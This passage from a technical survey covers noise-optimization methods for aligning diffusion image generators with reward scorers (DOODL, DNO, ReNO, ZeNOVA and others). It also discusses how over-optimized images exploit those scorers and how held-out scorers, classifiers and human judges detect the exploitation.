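"Close" is hard to define. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from $64 \times 64 \times 4 = 16{,}384$ random numbers, and the length of such a vector is almost always within two or three units of 128. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, yet a random draw never lands near it. When Tang and colleagues fed the all-zero vector to the generator, the image showed nothing recognizable. They also drew a random vector a quarter of the full size and repeated it four times, and again the image was poor. The repeated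 vector has the same expected squared length as real noise, so it would pass a check on length, but the network had never received noise that repeats.

The objective does not penalize such inputs. Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a ring with an outer radius of 1.2, then optimized the noise toward a target about 0.8 beyond the edge. After 1,000 gradient steps, every generated point lay outside the ring.

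Eyring and colleagues' argument also covers only departures from the base model. A scorer can overrate images that the generator occasionally makes from ordinary noise, like the glitches in the previous section's example. Optimization finds those images much sooner than random sampling does, and limiting the noise does not rule them out.

The frozen generator still constrains the search considerably. Eyring and colleagues rewarded a picture of a car for one color channel and penalized the other two, so a solid red or blue rectangle would have scored highest. An optimizer working directly on pixels would have moved directly toward that rectangle. Their optimizer recolored the car first and then began on the background, without collapsing the image to a solid color. About ten steps were enough for a satisfactory picture.

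### DOODL

Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for diffusion models in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*. Their method, DOODL, optimizes the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.4 through all 50 sampling steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which they estimated would take nearly a terabyte of memory for the leading models of the time.

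DOODL avoids the storage by using EDICT, a sampler that can run exactly in reverse. EDICT carries two copies of the noisy image, $x$ and $y$, and updates them in turn:

$$x' = a\,x + b\,\Theta(y), \qquad y' = a\,y + b\,\Theta(x').$$

$\Theta$ is the denoising network, and $a$ and $b$ come from the noise schedule. The change to $x$ depends only on $y$, so $x = (x' - b\,\Theta(y))/a$ recovers the old value exactly, and the same method recovers $y$. EDICT then mixes the two copies slightly, which is also reversible. During backpropagation, DOODL rebuilds each earlier state from the later one, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

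A round of DOODL goes as follows:

1. Generate an image from each copy of the noise, and score 16 random crops of both.
2. Backpropagate the average to the starting noise, multiply by the learning rate and clip every entry to at most 0.001 in size.
3. Combine this with 0.9 times the previous update, and apply the result along with a little fresh noise of standard deviation 0.01.
4. Average the two copies and rescale the result to the length of the original draw.

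Clipping limits the change in each entry of the noise to at most 0.01 per round, even if the gradient points the same way every round. Rescaling keeps the noise's length typical, but the repeated vector shows that a typical length alone does not make the noise normal.

Wallace and colleagues had people evaluate aesthetic guidance on eight prompts with 16 seeds each. Labelers picked the image that they thought most people would prefer visually. DOODL won 58 percent of comparisons against unguided images, drew 11 percent and lost 31 percent. It won 48 percent against one-step guidance, drew 7 percent and lost 45 percent. That is about 61 wins to 58 losses in 128 comparisons, which is no evidence of a difference between the two methods.

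This result is surprising because DOODL is designed to compute a more accurate gradient. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic predictor gives high scores mostly for vivid colors and contrast, which a rough gradient can produce just as well. They also found that DOODL deformed objects more often than one-step guidance did. This may be because an exact gradient lets the optimizer change shapes, and the aesthetic score does not reward keeping them intact.

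DOODL did better when the task depended on content. One test guided images toward a photograph of a particular dog while the prompt put the dog in a new setting. Most labelers agreed that the image showed the same dog in the right place for 14 percent of DOODL's images, compared with 1 percent for one-step guidance and 2 percent without guidance. DOODL also beat one-step guidance at improving 96 existing photographs with the aesthetic predictor, when labelers judged both whether the edit looked better and whether it preserved the content. The aesthetic study therefore shows only that a more accurate gradient toward a crude score did not make new images more attractive than a rougher gradient did.

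### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang and colleagues' Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) uses an ordinary sampler. To save memory, it stores only selected intermediate results and recomputes the rest during backpropagation, so a run fits in 15 to 20 gigabytes.

DNO's bigger change is that it optimizes the noise its SDE sampler injects at every step, as well as the starting noise. With 50 steps, that makes 51 arrays of 16,384 numbers, or about 836,000 numbers in total.

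More variables might be expected to slow the search down, but here they speed it up. Suppose the gradient of $r(M(z))$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Tang and colleagues prove that one gradient step of size $\ell$ then changes the expected score by

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{new}}] - \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{old}}] \;\ge\; \Big(\ell - \frac{\ell^2 L}{2}\Big)\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_z r(M(z))\big\|^2 .$$

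A small step raises the score by roughly $\ell$ times the squared length of the gradient. That squared length is a sum over all the arrays, so each array can add to the increase. Starting noise affects the picture only after passing through all 50 steps, while noise injected near the end can adjust a detail without disturbing the layout. Tang and colleagues attribute the speed to this finer control.

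They also show that the ODE sampler is a special case of the SDE sampler, which reproduces it exactly when the injected noise is a particular multiple of the network's own noise estimate. The best score that DNO can reach is therefore at least as high as the best score reachable by optimizing the starting noise alone. This doesn't establish which is faster, but in experiments the SDE version's score climbed faster, both on the ring and on Stable Diffusion with the aesthetic predictor.

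DNO's extra freedom weakens the protection that made noise optimization attractive. A change to the starting noise has to pass through the whole generator, which turns it into some kind of picture. The generator alters a pattern much less when it is injected a few steps from the end, as with late gradient guidance. DNO can therefore come closer to editing the image directly than DOODL or ReNO can.

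The plain objective also does nothing to make the process stop at a good picture. Tang and colleagues list three conditions under which progress ends: the scorer's gradient is zero at the current image; the image is at the edge of what the generator can make, so changing the noise no longer moves it; or every change the generator can make leaves the score the same. An image can meet any of these conditions when it no longer matches the prompt.

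On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 5.75 in one minute, 7.20 in three and 8.59 in five. Best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten minutes, enough time to generate about 300 images. Loss-guided diffusion scored no higher than 5.34. With PickScore as the target, DNO raised the score from 21.11 to 25.13 in five minutes, while best-of-N reached 22.09. A four-point gap on PickScore's scale predicts that 98 percent of people would choose the optimized image, but Tang and colleagues did not test this prediction with human judges. These runs included a regularizer that keeps the noise statistically typical, and the optimization is less constrained without it.

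Much of the optimization time is due to the number of denoising steps. With 20 steps instead of 50, the method reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 in one minute.

### ReNO

A gradient that passes back through 50 steps is multiplied by 50 Jacobians. If each one stretches the gradient by 5 percent, it ends up about 11 times as long, while shrinking it by 5 percent each time leaves about 8 percent of its original length. DOODL needed a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 30 for one-step guidance, and Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to gradients that grow along the chain.

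Reward-based Noise Optimization, or ReNO, avoids the problem by using a generator with only one step. Such generators are trained to imitate a slower diffusion model and go from noise to image in one network evaluation. ReNO then applies gradient ascent:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z \Big[ K(z) + \sum_i w_i\, r_i(M(z), c) \Big].$$

The $r_i$ are four scorers (ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP score), and the $w_i$ are their weights. $K(z)$ favors noise of typical length. ReNO limits the size of the gradient, runs for 50 rounds and returns the highest-scoring image it produced. Eyring and colleagues say that the true maximum would be undesirable because it might be an adversarial image that exploits the scorers. Stopping early is therefore meant to avoid such images as well as save time.

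GenEval again provides an independent check. Each cell gives the score before and after ReNO.

| Generator | GenEval average | Two objects | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.15 |
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.82 | 0.38 → 0.60 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.76 → 0.90 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.10 → 0.17 |
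| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.18 → 0.21 |

Position stayed poor everywhere, as expected from scorers that perform at chance on questions about position. The large improvement in counting is harder to explain, because the same scorers did little better than chance on the counting test described earlier. GenEval asks for only a few objects at a time, which may be easier to judge.

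People also preferred the images made with ReNO. In an Amazon Mechanical Turk study with long, varied prompts, SD-Turbo with ReNO won 77 percent of comparisons against SD-Turbo alone and more than 60 percent against SDXL, a larger model running 50 steps. HyperSDXL with ReNO won 54 percent against the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3. Eyring and colleagues warn that such studies can be noisy, and the rankings are dated because they compare generators from 2024 and earlier. The results are still evidence that modest noise optimization can produce real improvement, since an independent detector's results and human preferences improved along with the scores.

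ReNO took 20 to 50 seconds per image on an A100 GPU and used 15 to 50 gigabytes of memory, depending on the generator. In Eyring and colleagues' comparison, DOODL needed 20 minutes and 40 gigabytes with the CLIP score as its target, while ReNO needed 10 seconds and 10 gigabytes with the same target. DOODL raised color accuracy by 5.1 points and slightly lowered shape accuracy, while the CLIP-only version of ReNO raised color accuracy by 9.7 points and shape accuracy by 18.4. The two methods used different base generators, so the optimizer doesn't account for all of this gap.

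Part of ReNO's remaining runtime comes from decoding the latent into pixels for the scorer in every round. In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained a version of CLIP that takes latents directly as input. With one CLIP-based scorer, this cut the time per image from 11.59 to 9.11 seconds without hurting benchmark results.

### Searching without gradients

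Some scores have no usable gradient, such as the size of a compressed file or the output of a scorer behind a commercial interface that returns only a number. Best-of-N still works in these cases, and more elaborate searches are designed to use each image's score to guide later attempts.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with a local search that starts from one noise vector, tries a few neighbors at a fixed distance, moves to the best one and repeats. Ma and colleagues expected the local search to exploit the scorer less, because best-of-N can pick from the entire noise distribution at once.

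On FLUX.1-dev, with a budget equal to 96 images per prompt, best-of-N raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38 and local search raised it to 6.33. The average grade from a language model, based on five criteria, rose from 84.3 to 86.0 with best-of-N and 85.9 with local search. Best-of-N selection by ImageReward instead raised the grade to 87.1. But on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for attributes and relations between objects, picking the image with the highest aesthetic score out of 64 lowered the score for correct textures from 0.629 to 0.583, while picking by ImageReward raised it to 0.736.

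Ma, Tong and colleagues argue that the selected images remain within the distribution the model learned, unlike those of a badly fine-tuned generator. This is true by construction for best-of-N, because every candidate is a random sample from the model, and choosing the best of 96 adds a KL divergence of only about 3.6. The texture result shows the limit of that protection, since the scorer still picks the wrong images even when all of them are normal. The argument is weaker for methods that repeatedly adjust the noise, because the final vector is no longer a random draw.

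*Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) combines broad and local search. It uses about a fifth of its budget to try random noise vectors and keeps the best few as centers. It then changes a random subset of the numbers in each center. The search region around a center grows by half when this produces improvements and shrinks after repeated failures. After each batch, the centers move to the best vectors found so far. The table shows average target scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5. All the methods below OC-Flow used 400 scorer calls.

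| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | −0.16 | 0.246 | 2.5 |
| OC-Flow, which uses gradients | 0.42 | 0.277 | 335 |
| Best-of-N | 1.44 | 0.302 | 208 |
| Local search | 1.50 | 0.313 | 215 |
| CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary search | 1.56 | 0.319 | 227 |
| Trust-region search | 1.62 | 0.322 | 227 |

Best-of-N already achieves about 90 percent of the largest gain in ImageReward. On SDXL-Lightning, the other generator tested, CMA-ES scored slightly higher than the method of Schweiger and colleagues on both scorers, although they describe their method as consistently better than every alternative. All of these are scores the methods were optimizing, so we can't tell from them which method exploited the scorer most.

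OC-Flow's poor result should not count too heavily against gradients in general, because DNO easily beat best-of-N on the same generator. But it shows that using a gradient through a long sampling run can work less well than random sampling. In a separate molecule-design test, OC-Flow reduced the share of stable molecules from 88 to 68 percent, while trust-region search reduced it only to 86 percent.

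Tang and colleagues developed a method for cases where the generator has a gradient but the scorer doesn't. They perturb the noise slightly, generate a few neighboring images, estimate the scorer's gradient from the differences in score, and backpropagate this estimate through the generator. Adding random noise to the finished image instead worked badly for the aesthetic predictor, because it made the images grainy and unlike the predictor's training data.

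Doing without both gradients is much harder. The standard estimate tries $N$ random perturbations $\varepsilon_n$ of size $\delta$ and averages them according to how much each one helped:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\delta} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(R(z + \delta \varepsilon_n) - \bar R\big)\, \varepsilon_n, \qquad R(z) = r(M(z), c),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score. With 16 perturbations of 16,384 numbers, the estimate has a cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{16/16{,}384} \approx 0.03$ with the true gradient. Nearly all of it is random error, and adding that error round after round changes the length of the noise until the images fall apart.

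In *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues derived a gradient-free update from control theory and linked it to sampling from a reward-tilted distribution of noise. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) relates that update to natural evolution strategies, an older family of search methods that also average random perturbations weighted by score. Chang and Ye presented a more stable version, ZeNOVA, in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (October 2026).

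- **Wide steps before narrow ones.** ZeNOVA scores the perturbed vectors $\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,z + \sigma\varepsilon_n$ and averages the perturbations with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$. It lowers $\sigma$ from 0.9 to 0.1 during the run. Wide perturbations can find a signal even where the score is locally flat.
- **Separate control of length.** The method rotates the noise vector and adjusts its length independently, with a pull toward the length of real Gaussian noise. Errors in the estimated direction then mostly turn the vector without stretching it.
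- **Fresh starts.** Four of the 16 scorer calls per round go to entirely new random noise. ZeNOVA jumps to a new vector $z'$ with probability $\min\{1, e^{\lambda(R(z') - R(z))}\}$.

The underlying equations target the reward-tilted distribution of noise rather than the maximum reward. But Chang and Ye set $\lambda$ to 1,000 for most scorers. At that strength, an image with an ImageReward score 0.01 higher is favored by 22,000 to 1, so the method nearly maximizes the reward.

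The runs targeting ImageReward used 25 rounds, or 400 scorer calls, and those targeting PickScore used 50 rounds, or 800 calls. Chang and Ye checked each run with the scorer it did not target. The table also includes ORIGEN, another gradient-based method, which adds random noise during gradient ascent. The base scores differ between the two targets because their runs used different prompts. All results are for SDXL-Turbo.

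| Method | ImageReward (target) | PickScore (held-out) | PickScore (target) | ImageReward (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 1.05 | 22.88 | 21.54 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-N | 1.69 | 23.28 | 23.19 | 0.89 |
| ReNO | 1.74 | 22.96 | 25.10 | 0.78 |
| ORIGEN | 1.82 | 21.18 | 24.23 | 0.93 |
| ZeNOVA | 1.81 | 23.36 | 23.46 | 1.03 |

In ORIGEN's first run, ImageReward rose by 0.77 while PickScore fell by 1.70, a drop that corresponds to a prediction that only 15 percent of people would choose the optimized image over the original. ReNO shows a milder disagreement between the two scorers. When it optimized for PickScore, it achieved the highest PickScore but improved ImageReward less than best-of-N did.

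The comparison puts ReNO at a disadvantage, however. Eyring and colleagues designed it to run for 50 rounds with four scorers. Chang and Ye gave the gradient methods as many rounds as ZeNOVA had scorer calls, so ReNO ran for 400 or 800 rounds against a single scorer. The result shows how ReNO behaves without two of its main safeguards, and it doesn't show that optimizing with gradients inevitably leads to exploiting the scorer.

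ZeNOVA's advantage over best-of-N is also small. With PickScore as the target, it gains 0.26 points, which predicts that 57 percent of people would prefer its images. With GenEval as the target, Chang and Ye report a gain of 0.046 over the best competing gradient-free optimizer, but they leave out best-of-N, which scored higher than all the competing optimizers. ZeNOVA's gain over best-of-N is 0.010.

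In tests that removed ZeNOVA's parts one after another, separate control of length made the largest difference for ImageReward, raising the score from 1.40 to 1.70. The wide-to-narrow schedule mattered mainly for rendering text, where the score is often flat. Without the fresh starts, PickScore dropped to 23.19, the same as best-of-N.

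## What over-optimized images look like and how the exploit is detected

ORIGEN raised ImageReward but lowered PickScore. This disagreement was good reason to suspect the images, but it didn't show what was wrong with them. Over-optimized images have several kinds of faults, some of which cannot affect the score being optimized.

### Color, contrast and texture

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 rounds per image and showed the intermediate images. With the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 as target scorers, the images drifted toward oversaturated color and lost detail. More generally, they describe images from plain score maximization as high-contrast and unnatural. They chose these examples to show a rival method's weaknesses, so the images establish that the fault occurs but not how often.

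Saturation survives when a scorer shrinks the image, so all three scorers can respond to it, but they may respond with a higher score. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the aesthetic predictor mostly favors vivid color and contrast, which people also like up to a point. Zhai and colleagues count richer color among their method's improvements over the base model. The aesthetic predictor's formula is linear in CLIP's image vector, so nothing in it marks the point where rich color becomes garish.

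Zhai and colleagues also report unnatural lighting and textures. Lighting is coarse enough to affect the score, but fine texture may be lost when the image is shrunk to the scorers' 224-by-224 input. Shrinking merges about five pixels into one for a 512-by-512 image and about 21 for a 1,024-by-1,024 image. Texture that averages out doesn't change the score, so if another change introduces it as a side effect, nothing in the objective removes it.

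Texture that survives when the image is shrunk can raise the score, as adversarial patterns do. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) uses "reward hacking" mainly for this case, in which meaningless noise patterns raise the target score. That definition is too narrow to cover a clean, attractive picture of the wrong subject.

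### The fly that is not there

Zhai and colleagues also gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and ran DNO with the aesthetic predictor as the target. The image scored high but did not show a fly. The aesthetic predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so its score could not reflect the mismatch.

One explanation for reward hacking is distribution shift. Optimization produces images unlike those the scorer learned from, which makes its scores unreliable. That may explain the garish pictures, but it isn't needed to explain the missing fly. An attractive picture may fully deserve its aesthetic score even if it doesn't show what the user asked for. The mistake was to treat a score for looks alone as a measure of everything the user wanted.

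Images optimized for scores computed by formula lose content in the same way. Optimizing for darkness produced almost completely black images, including one that should have contained a white cat. Optimizing for a small compressed file left pictures of a blue pig and a yellow rabbit nearly blank. When Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX toward blueness without damping, one result was a flat blue image missing the artist and candles from the prompt.

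A scorer that receives the prompt could detect missing content, but it may still give the image a high score. Undamped ImageReward guidance lost the split in the miner's diorama, and *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimized for HPSv3 that scores high despite violating details of its prompt.

A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect a lack of variety across a set. Ma and colleagues documented this loss of variety in their study of inference-time search, using a generator that takes an ImageNet class label instead of a prompt. For each output, they generated many candidates and used a classifier to keep the one that best matched the label. The classifier was built on either CLIP or DINO, another image-recognition network. As the search grew, the selected images became easier to recognize but less varied, eventually to the point of mode collapse. Ma and colleagues call this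 "verifier hacking".

### Held-out scorers and shared errors

The most common check is to score the optimized images with scorers not used in the optimization. Kim and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the target. Their own method, Null-TTA, optimizes the vector that represents an empty prompt, while DAS samples several candidates in parallel.

| Scorer | No optimization | DNO | DAS | Null-TTA |
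|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (target) | 0.218 | 0.289 | 0.258 | 0.315 |
| HPSv2 | 0.279 | 0.290 | 0.289 | 0.294 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.232 | 5.075 | 5.382 | 5.431 |
| ImageReward | 0.339 | 0.396 | 0.871 | 0.946 |

These PickScores are a hundredth of the usual size, so DNO gained 7.1 points on the usual scale, which predicts that 99.9 percent of people would choose the optimized image. The ImageReward gain of 0.057 predicts that 51 percent would choose it, and the aesthetic score fell.

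HPSv2 would not have revealed the exploit, because it gives DNO and DAS nearly the same score, while ImageReward scores them almost half a point apart. HPSv2 shares its CLIP architecture with PickScore but not with ImageReward. One table can't prove that the architecture is the reason, but errors shared by HPSv2 and PickScore would produce this pattern.

Null-TTA passes the check because every held-out score rose, but its PickScore gain corresponds to a near-unanimous predicted preference, while its ImageReward gain corresponds to only 65 percent. Some of this difference may come from how the two scorers are calibrated, but even when every score rises, the gain on the target scorer can be largely specific to that scorer.

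A small model shows how much a shared error can hide. Let the target score be $r_1 = u + s + e_1$ and the held-out score $r_2 = u + s + e_2$, where $u$ is quality, $s$ is an error that both scorers make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are separate errors. Suppose all four are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. Among images that score 3 points above average on the target, the expected excess is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta r_1] = 3, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta r_2] = 2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta u] = 1.$$

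Two thirds of the gain also shows up in the held-out score, but half of that shared gain does not reflect better images. If the error shared by the two scorers were systematic, both scores could rise while quality fell. A drop in a held-out score is therefore more informative than a rise, though it can also come from the held-out scorer's own faults, such as CLIP's penalty for detail the prompt didn't request.

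Researchers still often treat a rise in other scorers' scores as evidence that the target scorer was not exploited. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) optimizes HPSv2, finds improved or competitive results on PickScore, CLIPScore, VQAScore and ImageReward, and describes this as "genuine improvement". Agreement from VQAScore and ImageReward is stronger evidence here than agreement from PickScore, which is most similar to HPSv2.

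CLIPScore, the usual measure of prompt match, is also a CLIP model, and it can be too coarse to show damage clearly. When Ma and colleagues searched for high aesthetic scores on FLUX, CLIPScore fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, a small change compared with the damage to textures that a similar search caused on T2I-CompBench. Searching for high CLIPScore instead lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68, so a drop in either score was at least some sign of over-optimizing the other.

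A benchmark can also share a network with the scorer being optimized. T2I-CompBench grades colors, shapes and textures with a question-answering version of BLIP, the network underneath ImageReward, although Eyring and colleagues describe the benchmark's tools, such as object detectors and models that answer questions about images, as unrelated to preference scorers. When ReNO optimized a single scorer on SD-Turbo, ImageReward raised color accuracy from 0.55 to 0.77, while the three CLIP-based scorers reached between 0.63 and 0.66. The shared network may explain some of that lead, but it can't explain all of it, because in the search by Ma and colleagues ImageReward also led on spatial relations, which an object detector graded.

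### Steering between ImageNet classes

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applied several independent checks at once. It steered a generator that takes an ImageNet class label and no text, so the prompt affects the image only through the scorer, as in a similar setup used by Sargood and colleagues. One can therefore give the generator the label "panda" and the scorer a prompt for a lion, then examine the resulting image. The sampler came from *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), which trains a network to quickly predict many possible finished images from one noisy image.

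The study covered 50 pairs of label and prompt, whose CLIP text vectors ranged from close to distant. For close pairs, steering could change the animal. With "panda" as the label and a prompt for a lion, a held-out classifier gave "lion" a probability of 0.81.

Past a certain distance, steering no longer produced the prompted class, but the target score hardly reacted:

| Check | Distant label and prompt | For comparison |
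|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 (target) | 0.34 | About the same when label and prompt match |
| Held-out classifiers, probability of the prompted class | About 0.14 | 0.81 for panda to lion |
| ImageReward | −0.71 | +0.30 when label and prompt match |

The images also lay far from both classes in the feature space of DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. Steering had produced images of neither the labeled class nor the prompted one, and HPSv2 rated them about as highly as proper matches. If the two ImageReward averages cover the same prompts, their difference predicts that only 27 percent of people would choose the steered image.

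The same pattern appeared with PickScore as the target, so the problem is not peculiar to HPSv2. However, the two scorers share an architecture, which makes this a weak test of whether the problem is general. The scorers can agree when the prompt names the generator's own class. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* reports that fine-tuning toward HPSv2 with such prompts raised HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore scores together.

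The sampler probably contributed to the failure along with the scorer. Exact sampling from the tilted distribution can only change how often the generator's own images appear. If a generator given the label "panda" practically never produces the prompted class, exact sampling should mostly return pandas that happen to score higher or, at very large $\lambda$, a few rare, odd images. Images far from both classes suggest that steering pushed the samples outside the generator's usual range and that HPSv2 failed to penalize them.

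The study also tested adding a classifier's validity signal $\pi$ to the target with weight $\kappa$, making the target $r + \kappa\pi$. As $\kappa$ grows, the images stay closer to a recognizable class, but the steering score falls. The study describes this as "a tradeoff, not a fix". The added signal doesn't improve how the scorer handles distant prompts, and a classifier in the target can no longer serve as an independent check.

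Classifiers are also limited as checks because they recognize only a fixed list of classes. A classifier can indicate that a picture doesn't show a lion, but not that the picture is garish or that the lion is missing a hat specified in the prompt. It might also assign a low probability to a good but unusual drawing of a lion.

The study treats all four checks (two classifiers, ImageReward and DINOv2) as proxies because they share a CLIP-style pretraining ecosystem. That reasoning seems slightly too strict for DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Still, the checks all rejected these images, and shared errors are a bigger worry when related scorers all rate an image highly.

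### Distance from the base model

Another approach is to measure how far the optimized images have moved from the base model's, regardless of quality. Zhai and colleagues did this with CMMD, which compares the CLIP vectors of two sets of images. The distance from 900 images made by the unoptimized generator was 0.281 for DNO's images and 0.063 for images from Zhai and colleagues' own method.

With the aesthetic predictor as the target, some movement is unavoidable. Its score is linear in CLIP's image vector $E(x)$, with weights $w$, so a gain of $\Delta$ in the average score requires the average vector to move by at least

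$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[E(x_{\text{new}})] - \mathbb{E}[E(x_{\text{old}})]\big\| \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{\|w\|}.$$

A distance based on a CLIP model similar to the scorer's will usually rise with any successful optimization, whether the image improves or exploits the scorer. Only movement beyond what the score gain requires is suspicious. For example, successfully steering an image from panda to lion moves it far from what the label "panda" normally produces, so a large distance would flag the good lions along with the failures.

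Sargood and colleagues use a better reference point, the distribution that steering was meant to produce. They measure how far the steered samples are from it, so intended shifts don't count against the method. This requires a good approximation of that distribution, which is easier to get in a controlled experiment than for an arbitrary prompt on FLUX.

Distances also describe sets of images, so they can't identify one bad picture among a hundred. They can be exploited like any other score. As a proof of concept, Ma and colleagues selected images to improve FID, the standard distance from real photographs, and FID improved. Because the search had targeted FID, the score was no longer an independent check on the results.

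### People and models as judges

Human judgment is closest to what the scorers are supposed to predict, but the result depends on what people are asked to judge. When labelers in the DOODL study compared new images, they judged only visual appeal, so a beautiful picture could win even with no fly in it.

Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and asked it to balance prompt adherence, realism and overall reward maximization. The last criterion partly reintroduces the reward whose reliability is in question. Still, GPT-4o and a group of 100 people both preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in about 80 percent of comparisons on animal prompts with the aesthetic target. Similar rates don't show that GPT-4o and the people chose the same images, but they are some reassurance that GPT-4o's judgments were not far off.

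Ma and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash grade each image from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, and averaged the five grades. If an image loses 20 points for accuracy but gains 10 on each of three other criteria, its average rises by two points.

The grader and T2I-CompBench ranked the scorers differently. The highest grade, 88.2, went to selection by average rank across three scorers (the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward), compared with 87.1 for ImageReward alone. On T2I-CompBench, ImageReward alone beat the combination in all six categories. Both results could be right, because T2I-CompBench tests only whether the picture matches the prompt.

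### Do separately optimized images become alike?

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic collapse" for the loss of recognizable content and "diversity collapse" for the loss of variety. The paper studies fine-tuned generators, where one change to the weights affects every later image. Noise optimization treats each image separately, so it isn't obvious that the resulting images should become similar to one another.

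Eyring and colleagues generated images from 50 seeds for each of about 100 prompts and found that the images were more varied after ReNO optimization. The table gives the average similarity between images, so lower numbers mean more variety. SD2.1 and SDXL are the slower models that the one-step generators were made from.

| Generator | LPIPS similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.382 | 0.770 |
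| SD-Turbo with ReNO | 0.246 | 0.712 |
| SD2.1, 50 steps | 0.243 | 0.623 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.391 | 0.835 |
| SDXL-Turbo with ReNO | 0.291 | 0.763 |
| SDXL, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.700 |

ReNO closed 98 percent of the gap in variety between SD-Turbo and SD2.1 when measured by LPIPS, but 39 percent when measured by DINO. LPIPS compares a network's responses patch by patch and is sensitive to local detail, while DINO depends more on what the picture contains. Much of the new variety may therefore be in texture and detail rather than in subject or composition.

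*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows that fast generators often return nearly the same picture for every seed. ReNO began with generators that had already lost much of their variety, so its results don't predict what hundreds of rounds on a more varied generator would do.

Eyring and colleagues suggest that ReNO adds structure to the noise and moves its mean away from the usual zero, which makes the noise vectors more diverse. When Harrington and colleagues optimized noise for variety, its broad, low-frequency patterns changed most, while its mean and spread stayed normal. Starting SDXL-Turbo from noise with slightly stronger low frequencies made the images more varied even without optimization. So structure in the noise can increase variety, but a shifted mean doesn't seem necessary.

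The sameness that Ma and colleagues found came mostly from best-of-N, and their local searches kept more variety. ReNO is also local, because each run starts from a different noise vector and takes only 50 steps. Given unlimited optimization, separate runs could still end at the same few high-scoring images. The evidence suggests that noise optimization doesn't have to cause collapse, but it covers only short runs with several scorers.

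Harrington and colleagues show more directly that the objective determines the outcome. They optimized sets of four images for both variety and HPSv2. On SDXL-Turbo, variety rose sharply and HPSv2 went from 0.284 to 0.292. On FLUX schnell, variety also rose, but HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.293.

Their main measure of variety was the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different images a set contains. It uses the eigenvalues $v_i$ of the table of similarities between $n$ images, divided by $n$:

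$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i v_i \log v_i\Big).$$

Four ordinary images from SDXL-Turbo had a Vendi score of 2.0, meaning they were only as diverse as two completely different images. Optimization raised the score to 4.0, the maximum, but it used the same DINOv2 features as the score, so this mainly shows that the optimization achieved its objective. DreamSim, a separate measure of visual difference, also rose, from 0.262 to 0.457.

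The Vendi score avoids a weakness of average pairwise distance, which can be the same for a set with duplicates and a set without. If three images are identical and the fourth is completely different, three of the six pairs have distance 1, so the average is 0.5. Four images that are all at distance 0.5 from one another have the same average, but their Vendi score is 2.9, compared with 1.8 for the set with three identical images. In a user study, people preferred sets optimized with measures of this kind to sets optimized for average DINO distance.

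All of these measures can miss a shared style. For example, the difference between two images might be the sum of a layout part and a color part. If optimization raises the layout part from 1.0 to 1.6 and reduces the color part from 0.5 to zero, the total rises from 1.5 to 1.6 even though every image now has the same palette. DINO is poor at detecting this because it is trained to treat recolored versions of a photograph as the same image.

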